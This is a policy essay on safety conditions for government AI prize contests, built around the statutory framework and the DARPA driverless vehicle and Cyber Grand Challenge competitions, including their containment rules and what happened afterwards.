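# Should Government Prize Challenges That Accelerate AI Carry Safety Conditions?

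## What prize challenges are and what a safety condition could be

A prize challenge is a contest in which a sponsor sets a goal and pays those who reach it or come closest, instead of funding chosen researchers in advance. Governments have run such contests since at least 1714, when Britain offered a prize for a practical way to determine a ship's longitude. Napoleon's government later offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its troops. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, Nicolas Appert won the French prize in 1809 for heating food in sealed jars and had to publish his method as a condition of the reward.

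In this century, governments have used prizes to speed up work on AI, including driverless vehicles, automated hacking and patching, air combat, drone swarms and national language models. Unlike a recipe for canned food, a program that breaks into computers could endanger people if published, so the terms of the prize matter. A safety condition is a rule of entry, scoring or payment meant to reduce harm from the contest or from what it produces. Governments have taken quite different approaches to attaching such rules to contests meant to speed up AI.

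### Paying for results

An agency that awards a grant or contract picks an organisation, agrees on the work, and pays as the work proceeds. In a prize contest, the agency announces a problem, takes submissions from anyone eligible, and rewards work already done. The General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other US agencies run contests, draws this contrast on its guidance page *Prize competitions*. The *2023 Challenge.Gov Toolkit* (2023), the federal manual for contest managers, describes grants as a "push" that pays for research inputs and prizes as a "pull" that pays for outcomes.

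Because the sponsor pays only for success, it can set a goal that would look reckless in a contract, and it doesn't have to guess which team or method will succeed. The *Toolkit* says the cost of failure "shifts almost entirely to the innovator" and that this often narrows the field to people who can afford to lose. Some sponsors reduce the problem by paying in phases. A team with no record of government work competes on the same terms as an established contractor.

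These features make a prize harder to supervise than a contract. A contracting officer knows who is doing the work, can write duties into the agreement and can stop paying. A prize sponsor may not learn what entrants have built until they submit it, but does have the rulebook, which every entrant accepts at registration.

In the United States, the sums are small but growing. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, counted 17 federal AI and cyber contests worth $5.8 million in 2020, and 27 worth about $36 million in 2024. The Department of Defense ran 19 of those 27 and put up $32.8 million, or 91% of the money. For the 2024 count, CSET reviewed all 129 federal contests that year and included those that explicitly mentioned AI or cyber, or that asked for algorithms, models or autonomous decisions based on data. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford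 and Wulkan, 2021) gives the same 2020 figures for AI-focused contests alone, so part of the sixfold growth in money may come from a wider definition.

Crawford and Wulkan found 814 federal contests of every kind between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prizes, or roughly 0.02% of federal research and development spending over the same years. But the prize money understates the effort that goes into a contest, because running the event can cost as much as the prizes and the losing teams spend their own money.

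### What the law requires

In 2010, Congress gave every federal agency the power to run prize contests. Subsection (i) of the statute, 15 U.S.C. 3719 (*Prize competitions*), deals with accidents. Every registered entrant must agree to assume all risks of taking part and to waive claims against the government, its contractors, its suppliers and other related parties for injury, death or financial loss, even where negligence caused the harm. The only general exception is wilful misconduct. Entrants must also carry liability insurance, or show that they could pay claims themselves, in an amount the agency sets. This must cover death, injury or property damage that contest activities cause to third parties, as well as damage to government property. Entrants also indemnify the government against third-party claims, meaning that they pay in its place.

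An agency may waive the insurance requirement, which also removes the indemnity requirement. Congress set no test for when a waiver is proper, but the director of the White House science office must list each one with a detailed explanation. An agency must also require entrants in every contest under this statute to give up claims against the government, and it cannot waive that requirement. But it may not make them give up claims over its own unauthorised use or disclosure of their trade secrets and intellectual property.

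In 2026, for example, the US Department of Health and Human Services offered $490,000 for software that turns exported patient records into something a patient or doctor can read. Its *Announcement of Requirements and Registration for “EHIgnite Challenge”* (2026) required entrants to give up their claims, as the statute demands. It did not require insurance or an indemnity, because the department had considered how likely claims for death, injury or damage were.

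Subsection (j) bars the government from gaining any interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. By default, winners own what they built and decide who gets it. A sponsor that wants the code published, or kept from certain users, has to put that into terms that entrants accept.

These rules settle who pays if something goes wrong at the contest, but they cover very little of what happens afterwards. The insurance would cover injuries to a spectator hit by a robot. It probably wouldn't cover harm done by a criminal who downloads the winning program two years later, because the insured harm must result from an activity "carried out in connection with participation". The indemnity extends to claims "arising from or related to" contest activities, which a lawyer might argue is broader. Only US citizens, permanent residents and US-based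 companies can win cash, but this doesn't stop the technology from spreading abroad.

Subsection (o) comes closest to addressing misuse, but it protects the sponsor. Offering a prize does not make the government responsible for entrants' compliance with federal law, including export-control and nonproliferation law, though entrants must still obey those laws. Congress did not ask for an assessment of hazards in either the public notice that opens a contest or the report that the White House must send to Congress every two years. But an agency can add safety conditions, because it writes the eligibility rules and the basis for choosing a winner.

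Many contests do not run under this statute. Agencies reported 199 active contests in fiscal year 2022, of which 84 used it, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024). Reporting is voluntary, so the true total is probably higher. The Pentagon reported three contests under the statute in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 and 24 under other authorities, according to the office's *Appendices for the Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024).

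The Pentagon has had a prize statute since 1999, now at 10 U.S.C. 4025. The statute, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, contains no terms on insurance, surrender of claims, intellectual property or safety. It does require a senior official to approve any prize worth more than $20 million, or more than $2 million in cash, and Congress must be notified of contracts above $20 million within 15 days of the award. The notice covers the contract's value, the technology and the benefit to the military mission. If the pattern of 2021 and 2022 still held in 2024, no prize statute required safety terms for most of the federal AI and cyber prize money awarded that year, so any protection had to come from the contests' own rules or from other law.

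Federal guidance does not call for safety conditions. The *Toolkit* tells managers to cover eligibility, intellectual property, liability and privacy in their terms and conditions, and it warns that artificial constraints can put off entrants. It does note that the Department of Energy treats prize competitions as major federal actions that need environmental review, which is one precedent for examining consequences before launch.

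### Three risks

The risk that the general statute handles is an accident at the event, such as a driverless car leaving the course, a drone falling on a crowd, or a hacking program escaping onto the internet. The harm happens during the contest and close to it, the sponsor can foresee the hazard, and insurers know how to price at least the physical risks.

Misuse of the product comes later and hurts people outside the contest. Software security shows why it is hard to prevent. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. Exploits and patches both start with finding the flaw, so a machine that finds flaws for defenders can also find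 them for attackers, a property usually called dual use.

The third risk is a faster race. A contest may cause a capability to arrive sooner, and how much sooner is the contest's counterfactual acceleration. It may also persuade rival companies or states that they need to hurry. Either way, society has less time to prepare defences. No single act causes this harm, and no particular victim can sue over it. Writing a rule against it is also awkward, because Congress authorised prizes to "stimulate innovation".

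### Six kinds of condition

A sponsor that wants to reduce these risks can choose among six kinds of rule.

| Condition | What the sponsor requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Technical or physical separation that keeps a contest system from affecting anything outside the contest, such as a closed course or an isolated network | Accidents |
| Conduct rules | Limits on what entrants and their systems may do during the event, with a power to stop or disqualify them | Accidents |
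| Safety scoring | Points for safe behaviour, or penalties for damage | Accidents; to some extent misuse |
| Disclosure terms | What entrants must reveal, to whom and when, such as reporting a software flaw to its maintainers before publishing it | Misuse |
| Release or licensing terms | Who may have the product and on what terms, from compulsory open-source publication to restricted access | Misuse; the spread of the capability to rivals |
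| Duties after the award | Continuing obligations on winners, such as fixing faults, watching for abuse or reporting incidents | Misuse |

Containment and conduct rules are the easiest to enforce because the sponsor controls the site and has referees present, but they stop working when the event ends. Crawford and Wulkan describe how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a network for the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge with its own operating system and no connection to the internet. This protected everyone outside the contest while it ran, but did not limit what the teams could do with their methods afterward.

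The effects of scoring can last longer, because teams design for the points and the design stays in the product. DARPA took points from teams whose patches interrupted the services they were defending, which gave every team a reason to build a patcher that kept services running. Scoring can also draw effort away from safety. In the patient-records contest, the Department of Health and Human Services offered up to 15 of 100 points for privacy and security, and up to 20 bonus points for using AI. Entrants had to obey privacy law, and the AI had to be transparent and explainable, but a team short of time could still gain more points by adding AI than by improving its protection of the data.

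Disclosure and release terms are the two kinds of condition that can backfire. An open-source requirement makes entrants publish their code under a licence that lets anyone use it. If the code finds software flaws, the requirement gives it to attackers as well as to thousands of defenders who could never have bought such a tool. Whether the requirement counts as a safety condition depends on which group can make better use of the code, and how soon. The answer may differ between a program that writes patches and one that flies a fighter aircraft.

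Duties that apply after the award are hard to enforce, because a sponsor that has already paid the prize has little left to withhold. The health department's notice also does not limit how winners spend their prize money. A sponsor can address this by holding back part of the money until a later stage. Under its own statute, the Pentagon can also award a procurement contract as the prize and write continuing obligations into it.

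None of the six conditions does much about the faster race, apart from release terms that slow a capability's spread. A sponsor worried about speed has to reconsider whether to pay for a better attacker or a better defender, or whether to hold the contest at all. The general statute requires agencies to consult widely when they select topics, which would be the natural time to raise these questions.

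### The case for conditions and the case against

A government that funds a prize to speed up a capability shares responsibility for the consequences. Before launch, it alone writes the rules that every entrant must accept, but it loses most of that power once it has paid the winner. Much of the appeal of prizes is that they attract people whom no contracting officer or review board supervises, which is also why the rules should include some supervision. A team working alone may have no financial reason to pay for an isolated test network or to keep a newly found flaw private until the maintainers have fixed it. Public money can provide that reason. Even if the capability would have arrived anyway, the contest is one of the few chances a government has to see who is building it and ask for something in return.

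Opponents can reply that prizes work because they leave people alone. Every condition requires time and legal advice, which is hardest on the small outside teams that contests exist to attract, while a large company can ignore a prize too small to matter to it. A rule that binds only the people competing for $36 million a year cannot slow developers who do not want the money, and it may drive able teams from a setting with referees and public results into one that has neither. When a contest seeks a defensive tool, delay leaves software unpatched. Criminal law, export controls and ordinary liability already cover some of the worst conduct. The Congressional Research Service found limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation, so it is unclear how much acceleration there is to guard against. The sponsor must also write its rules before anyone knows what will win, so it may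 guard against the wrong hazard. For example, a secrecy clause aimed at attackers could also keep a working patch from a hospital.

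## DARPA's driverless vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

The Pentagon first used its 1999 prize authority on driverless vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. But by 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could average 15 to 20 miles an hour over rough ground, and it hoped to attract people who had never worked on a Pentagon problem. It ran two desert races, the Grand Challenges, and then the Urban Challenge, on the streets of a closed air base. Two decades later the technology carries paying passengers, so the races are a good test of how much a contest's safety rules can affect the later use of a technology.

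### Three races

| Year | Applications | Finalists | Course | Finishers | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 106 | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 142 miles of desert | None | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 195 | 23 | 132 miles of desert | 5, of which 4 beat the time limit | $2 million |
| 2007 | 89 | 11 | 60 miles of streets | 6 | $3.5 million, shared by the top three |

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. No vehicle finished, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each failed. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, veering off a mountain switchback after 7.4 miles, or 7.5 according to DARPA (2014). One vehicle flipped at its first right-angle turn, and a high school team's entry hit a wall in the start area. In Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), DARPA's director, Tony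 Tether, said "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course". The agency mainly wanted more people to think hard about navigation software.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a desert course of similar length. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. A second Carnegie Mellon vehicle and one from a Louisiana team also beat the ten-hour limit, while TerraMax, a large military truck, stopped overnight and finished the next day. DARPA (2006) attributed the difference in results to software in its report to Congress, since every vehicle in the race was mechanically capable of finishing.

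The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, followed by Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin, and vehicles from MIT, Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania also finished. DARPA reports on its archived page that Junior crossed the line first and Boss a minute later, but on its current page it puts Boss 19 minutes ahead. The vehicles started one by one, so the 19 minutes is probably the difference in running time.

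This last race was partly a conventional research programme. DARPA (2006) offered teams up to $1 million each for development, in return for limited licence rights to the technology. Eleven teams received the money, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from Princeton's student team, PAVE. Congress had declined to extend DARPA's prize authority, so for a time the winners were due to receive only trophies. A senior Pentagon official then approved the $3.5 million in prize money, according to The Register's *Feds pony up $3.5m for robot race* (2006).

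### Safety rules on the course

An early draft of DARPA's *Rules* for the 2004 race required each team to carry $1 million of liability cover. DARPA had dropped this requirement by the April 2003 version, after hearing from prospective entrants. It also told teams that they no longer had to build an emergency stop or supply a safety vehicle, because DARPA would provide both. This is one answer to the complaint that safety conditions drive away small teams, since the high school team competed under the same protections as Carnegie Mellon without having to pay for them.

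The emergency stop, or E-stop, was a radio receiver that DARPA lent to every team. A normal stop halted the vehicle but left its systems running so it could start again. A disable stop shut down the engine and as many other systems as necessary, and DARPA reserved it for vehicles that had failed to respond to a normal stop or been disqualified. Each vehicle also needed an external stop button, with instructions in English and Spanish, that a person could press safely while the vehicle moved at walking pace. A loud intermittent alarm and amber lights had to run for at least five seconds before the vehicle moved.

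To enter, a team had to submit a technical paper describing its vehicle, including safety and environmental effects. DARPA would disqualify a vehicle that arrived looking substantially different from the description. In 2005, pairs of DARPA staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a 200-metre course. They were looking for likely finishers, but the visits also screened out vehicles that could not stay inside a boundary or avoid an obstacle. The 43 semi-finalists then had to pass a safety check and an emergency-stop test before they could attempt the qualifying course at a California speedway.

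Teams could fail the emergency-stop (E-stop) test. In October 2007, a computer on Princeton's vehicle crashed before the vehicle left the start line, and then the navigation software could not determine the vehicle's location. The team ran out of time and had to book another test, according to PAVE's *Urban Challenge Blog* (2007).

On race day in 2005, a DARPA crew followed each vehicle in a pickup truck fitted with an emergency-stop transmitter, and a command centre tracked the whole field. Either the crew or the command centre could order a stop if danger was developing. The 2004 rules had already disqualified any vehicle that crossed the edge of the route or broke a speed limit, and DARPA refused any design that relied on crushing obstacles or pushing them aside.

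A team could lose the race because of these precautions. In 2004 the vehicle from Digital Auto Drive, a California team, had covered six miles when DARPA paused it to let a tow truck through. A football-sized rock then kept it from moving again, and it finished third in distance.

The desert route also brought in officials who had no stake in the race. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, gave DARPA a four-year permit, and its permit for the 2005 event helped limit the field to 25 vehicles. DARPA obtained a formal opinion from the Fish and Wildlife Service under the Endangered Species Act, paid for biological surveys and put environmental monitors on its staff. DARPA's own rules banned vehicles from damaging the land or carrying abnormally hazardous materials.

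DARPA spent about $12 million staging the 2004 race, based on Route Fifty's figures, and $7.8 million on the next one, on top of the prize. It did not report safety as a separate cost, but the 2005 tracking network alone needed towers on four hilltops spread over 500 square miles. DARPA mentioned no injuries in either of its reports to Congress, but it stated in its rules that it made no representation about the safety of any vehicle.

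The rules dealt much less with what happened to the technology. DARPA claimed no intellectual property from the 2004 teams. It published their technical papers after the race, and later the 2005 papers, to help teams and other roboticists exchange ideas. This disclosure term spread the technology, and nobody seems to have treated that as a risk.

### Traffic law as a judging criterion

In the earlier desert races, DARPA could clear the route and concentrate on keeping vehicles inside it. In 2007, each robot shared the streets with up to ten others and with 30 Ford Tauruses driven by professionals in safety cages. DARPA therefore needed a standard for safe behaviour around other vehicles, and it used the California traffic code.

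DARPA broke the traffic code down into things an observer could check. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists them: staying in lane, keeping to speed limits, halting at stop lines, leaving enough distance behind the car in front and proceeding in the correct order at intersections. The list also included excess delay, which stopped a team from scoring well by driving too slowly. During the final, officials reportedly removed two vehicles for driving so slowly that they held up traffic, according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*.

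The qualifying event used three courses: one for merging, one for lane-keeping and parking, and one for four-way stops and blocked roads. The Stanford Racing Team wrote in its log that its car, Junior, made a mistake on every course and had to repeat the merging test before it qualified. Over eight days of tests, the robots struck one traffic car. In the final, DARPA staff around the course noted unsafe behaviour, and judges analysed infractions and running times overnight. The judges added time penalties for dangerous driving, so a fast vehicle could lose to a more careful one.

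This changed what the teams set out to build. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, describes MIT's goal as a vehicle that could pass the California driving test. But DARPA tested only part of what a driver has to do, since the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the final, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet bumped into each other at walking pace. Both went on to finish. The two teams then compared their data, and Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) used data from both vehicles to reconstruct the accident in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

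Skynet had been trying to turn at an intersection lined with concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane too narrow, and small errors in its laser readings kept making the way ahead look blocked. It stopped, started, reacted to an obstacle that didn't exist and reversed towards the stop line.

Talos should have been waiting behind the truck following Skynet. But a mapping bug had made its lane three metres too wide, so it drove round the truck and then tried to pass Skynet as well. Talos registered an object as moving only if it was travelling at more than 3 metres per second, because a lower threshold produced too many false alarms. Skynet was now rolling forward at 1.5 metres per second, so Talos's software treated it as stationary, and Talos turned across its path. Skynet did not react, because Talos was outside the lane that Skynet's software was monitoring.

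Apart from the mapping bug, Fletcher and colleagues blamed hard trade-offs more than simple errors. They also found that both vehicles had put too much weight on staying in lane. The teams had tuned them to get into lane quickly, which made sense in the qualifying test, where a slow merge left a robot facing oncoming traffic. Where the vehicles collided, all the traffic ran one way, so leaving the lane would have done little harm. Fletcher and colleagues suggested that the software should relax its lane limits in an emergency to avoid a crash. Traffic-law judging had improved the vehicles' driving, but it had also encouraged the emphasis on lane-keeping that contributed to the accident.

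A human with a stop button could not prevent every collision. According to the logs, DARPA paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact, which was too late. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race, including an earlier bump between Talos and a German vehicle. DARPA's pauses did prevent some crashes. In one case, the University of Pennsylvania's vehicle began to move into a lane where another robot had stopped, and DARPA halted it in time. But DARPA had created that hazard by pausing the other robot so that its chase vehicle could catch up.

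McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), whose Ford-led team reached the final, tried to estimate how far the vehicles were from human driving in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate of α per mile. The chance P of finishing a course of x miles is then e^(−αx), so α = −ln(P)/x. In 2005, 5 of 23 vehicles finished 132 miles, which gives about 0.012 failures per mile. In 2007, 6 of 11 finished 60 miles, which gives about 0.010.

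By this measure, vehicles in both races failed roughly once every 100 miles. American drivers travelled about 1.1 million miles between injuries and 69 million between deaths. The comparison is crude, as McBride and colleagues acknowledged, because most failures in the races hurt nobody and the two courses were very different. Still, vehicles that failed this often could share a road with people only because someone followed each one with a stop button.

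### From the races to paid driverless rides

Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and recruited heavily from the races. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran it. Chris Urmson came from Carnegie Mellon's winning team and Mike Montemerlo from Stanford's. Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races, also joined. They brought methods from the races, such as locating a car by matching its laser readings to a detailed map.

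The races also helped create a market for lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Digital Auto Drive relied on stereo cameras in 2004. Its founders, David and Bruce Hall, owned a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, and for 2005 they built a rotating lidar with 64 sensors that scanned in every direction. Their vehicle covered only 26 miles, but Velodyne later sold the device to other teams, and five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one.

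Other lidar suppliers followed Velodyne, and two Chinese companies, Hesai and RoboSense, eventually became the largest. In 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies. Stricter licensing of the races' technology probably would not have prevented these companies' growth, because foreign firms could still have designed their own lidar once Velodyne had shown that customers wanted it.

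Paid service took much longer to arrive than the progress between the first two races might have suggested. McBride and colleagues had correctly dismissed predictions of mass-produced driverless cars by 2015. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and launched a paid taxi service around Phoenix in 2018, at first mostly with safety drivers. Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service in China. The armed forces, for whom DARPA held the races, missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin.

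DARPA takes much of the credit for the driverless vehicle industry. Its timeline page, *Grand Challenge*, traces the research community behind later driverless fleets to the races. Car Revs Daily's *Fifteen Self-Driving Cars Tried to Cross the Desert for a Million Dollars* (2026) calls the 2004 race the field's "Big Bang".

Cars had driven themselves long before DARPA's races. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns of the Bundeswehr University Munich got a van to drive itself on an empty autobahn. In 1995, his team's car travelled from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, mostly under its own control. The same year, two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. These were motorway journeys with a person ready to take over, so they did not solve the problems that DARPA set, but they trained people and produced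 methods that the race teams relied on. Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s, and Thrun had taught there before he moved to Stanford.

The races probably brought forward the start of the driverless vehicle industry, though saying they founded it goes too far. They showed that a vehicle could travel long distances with nobody aboard, and they brought together the people Google would later hire. In 2004, DARPA told Congress that without the races, much progress was doubtful unless somebody invested substantially more. That may well be true, but DARPA was arguing for its own next race.

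### Where the contest rules ended

DARPA's protections depended on its control of the site. Under its rules, teams that tested on public land before the races did so at their own risk, subject to any applicable local, state and federal guidelines. When Google took its driverless cars onto public roads in 2009, no state had a law written for them. Nevada passed the first in 2011, and California followed in 2012.

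To test on a public road, California required a manufacturer to have a permit, $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, and a trained driver ready to take over (Autoblog, 2014). The manufacturer also had to report collisions. These conditions resemble DARPA's qualifying tests and chase crews, but unlike DARPA's, they apply for as long as the company uses the road. In October 2023, for instance, California suspended the driverless permits of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

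Other contests carried over DARPA's own rules more directly. The European Land Robot Trial's rules for 2026 (ELROB, 2025) still have sections on wireless emergency stops and environmental impact.

A contest rule could have done little to improve safety on public roads, as the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows. In December 2016, Uber refused to apply for a California permit. The state revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required far less. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night.

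The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, including between a vehicle and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

An emergency stop would not have helped, because the driver could already brake. DARPA's chase crews did better partly because they worked for only a single day and had good reason to expect trouble. Uber could have copied that vigilance, but no contest could have made it do so. The Board found that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. A qualifying test might have exposed this fault, but only if it had included them. Judging vehicles by the traffic code would not necessarily have fixed the fault, and might even have encouraged engineers to assume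 that everyone else obeys the code.

Duties on the winners would not have covered Uber either, because it was founded in 2009, after the races had ended. Uber built up its driverless car team in 2015, largely by hiring about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. A condition attached to the prize would have bound the winning team, but not its engineers' work for a new employer.

The races left one relevant lesson. In a 2007 trial run, MIT's software briefly lost track of a car at an intersection. When the software detected the car again, it treated it as a new arrival, and Talos took the other car's turn. MIT redesigned its software so that it no longer depended on classifying objects as vehicles, and Fletcher and colleagues published an account the following year. A decade later, Uber's software had a similar but not identical fault, losing an object's history when the object's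 label changed. DARPA could have required every finalist to publish an analysis like MIT and Cornell's, which would have made more such warnings public. Making a company act on them was the responsibility of whoever controlled the road, and the Board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death.

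## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 and the Chinese contests modelled on it

DARPA wanted to do for software security what its races had done for driverless vehicles. In August 2016 it held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven machines attacked and defended test programs for hours without human operators. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Thirteen months later China held a contest closely modelled on DARPA's, which a Chinese military university won.

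### How the machines scored

Experts who could fix software flaws were scarce, and according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), a skilled analyst often needed weeks or months for one problem. DARPA wanted to give the whole job to a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities on its own. DARPA took the format from capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers defend their own servers while breaking into everyone else's. DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, had hosted the longest-running annual version for more than two decades. DARPA banned all human help during play and kept its methods for catching cheats secret so that they would stay effective.

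More than 100 American teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to David Brumley's *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Brumley is a Carnegie Mellon professor whose company, ForAllSecure, built the winning system, Mayhem, so he writes as a participant and with some pride.

In the qualifying round, DARPA gave every team the same flawed programs as compiled machine code, without the source code. The 2014 plan called for more than 100 programs. Each team's machine had to supply inputs that triggered the flaws, along with repaired versions of the programs that still worked. A machine that repaired nothing scored zero, however many flaws it found, so a system that only attacked could not reach the final.

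A system that only defended was also unlikely to do well. DARPA planned to put each finalist through three trials against a simulated opponent: keeping a program running, blocking attacks on it, and triggering a flaw in the opponent's copy. Teams could prepare for these trials by hand, but DARPA could disqualify any team that failed. DARPA was therefore paying for offence as well as defence, although attacks also have a defensive use. An input that crashes a program proves that the flaw is real, and a rival's attack tests whether a patch works.

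The final ran for more than 95 rounds. An attack earned points if it worked against the versions of the software that rivals were running, patched or not. DARPA's scoring system also checked every patch for remaining holes, lost functions and extra memory use. It then passed each team's patches to the other teams' machines, which could copy them or look for a way around them. DARPA hid the source of all network traffic, so a machine could not block its opponents by address and had to judge each message by its contents.

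This scoring shaped how Mayhem handled a flaw. Before changing a program, Mayhem generated tests of its normal behaviour. It then built several candidate patches, replayed the tests on each and used the measured results to choose one. If a patch added more than about 5% to a program's overhead, Mayhem might leave the known flaw in place unless a rival seemed to be attacking it. Administrators do something similar when they refuse a patch that would break their system. But points for keeping software running can also reward a machine for leaving a known flaw unpatched.

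ForAllSecure won the $2 million. TECHx, a team from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second, and Shellphish, a group of graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third. The other finalists included a two-person team from the University of Idaho and the defence contractor Raytheon. DARPA supplied the sealed network, as it had supplied the emergency stops for the desert races, so small teams did not have to pay for containment.

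### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON invited the winning machine to compete against 14 human teams in its own contest, which started the next day. Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team above it. Carnegie Mellon's own hacking team, which Brumley advised, won with 113,555 points. Brumley reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

Brumley's explanation is that people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was better at precision and brute force. The Carnegie Mellon students once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem, which could track the program's exact state through many branches, produced an attack in a fraction of a second.

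According to *Robot Hacking Games*, Dakota Cary's 2021 study for CSET, ForAllSecure later won a contract to deploy Mayhem on Defense Department systems. Other competitors sold their systems to security firms. But Cary found that five years after the final, users still deployed the technology piecemeal, mostly to find flaws. They did not trust it to patch software automatically, and most attacks still needed a person's help. The contest improved flaw-finding before it produced the self-healing network its sponsor had advertised.

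The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that AI agents have since beaten most of their human opponents in two large tournaments run by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems. Cary points out that no system in the 2016 final, including Mayhem, used machine learning. They all relied on reasoning procedures that their builders had written in advance, so the Cyber Grand Challenge deserves little credit for what language models can now do.

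### DECREE and the air gap

The 15 supercomputers on the stage had no network link to the outside (an air gap), according to the US Department of Defense's *DARPA* news report on the event. The contest's special operating system, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment (DECREE), was a second barrier that would have protected outsiders even if somebody had carried an attack out of the room.

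In June 2014, DARPA released DECREE, an extension of the widely used free operating system Linux. Anyone could download DECREE, which DARPA described as "incompatible with any other software in the world". Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things they cannot do alone, such as opening a file or starting another program. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but DECREE had only seven, which let a program end, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and obtain random numbers.

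A team's successful attack would not have worked on a bank, for example. It was an input tailored to one flaw in one test program, and no bank ran that program. A bank could not have run the program by accident either, because DECREE programs had their own file format.

Anyone rewriting the attack for a real target would have had to add the part that does the damage. An intruder who takes over an ordinary program usually then reads files or launches other software. Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the DEF CON contest, explained to its players that a DECREE program could not open a file. The teams therefore had no reason to build that stage. Cary adds that the attacks were only proofs. An automated referee confirmed that each one would work and adjusted the scores, and no machine installed malicious software on another.

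The system's simplicity also had a scientific purpose. A DECREE program given the same starting conditions and inputs behaved identically every time, so DARPA could replay and score each attack reliably. This kind of safety condition adds unusually little burden, because the sponsor would have wanted much of it anyway.

Using a simplified system made the contest less realistic. Mike Walker, who ran it for DARPA, told the audience that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research system and that the flaws they found, though impressive, were less complex than those in real software. The prototypes still needed a huge amount of engineering before anyone could use them to guard a working network. Simplifying the system in this way delays the tools' benefits as well as their dangers. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, launched in 2023, used real software and so lost this protection.

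### What the teams could take home

Attacks written for DECREE would not work outside it, but the knowledge of how to make them could be used elsewhere. DECREE programs used the same processor instructions as ordinary PC software, so a method for analysing one could be adapted to the other. Mayhem combined two such methods, neither of which depends on DECREE. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path. Fuzzing runs the program on many altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of the flaws that Mayhem found, often after symbolic execution had brought it to a promising part of the code.

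Brumley's group had already shown this in a separate study, in which they ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux in everyday use. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 attacks that gave control of a command line, at about $21 per attack. Brumley compares this with the $145,000 that one of the world's best hackers earned for three working attacks at Pwn2Own, a commercial hacking contest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere had been doing such work for years before DARPA offered a prize, which limits how much acceleration can be credited to the contest. It also means that the technology in the contest's sealed room already existed outside it.

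DARPA's rules placed very few controls on what teams built. As in the 2004 desert race, the agency claimed no rights in the work that self-funded teams, called the Open Track in this contest, did for the competition. It barred anyone on the US sanctions list and required the entrant itself to be American, but team members could be of any nationality.

The agency promised to release the final's logs into the public domain, including network traffic and every modified program. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive goes further, offering the test programs, the teams' submissions, the scores and the supporting tools free for research or "to assist in hosting a similar event". The attacks in these logs are harmless for the reasons already given, but the archive's scored examples are useful to anyone who wants to build or test such a machine.

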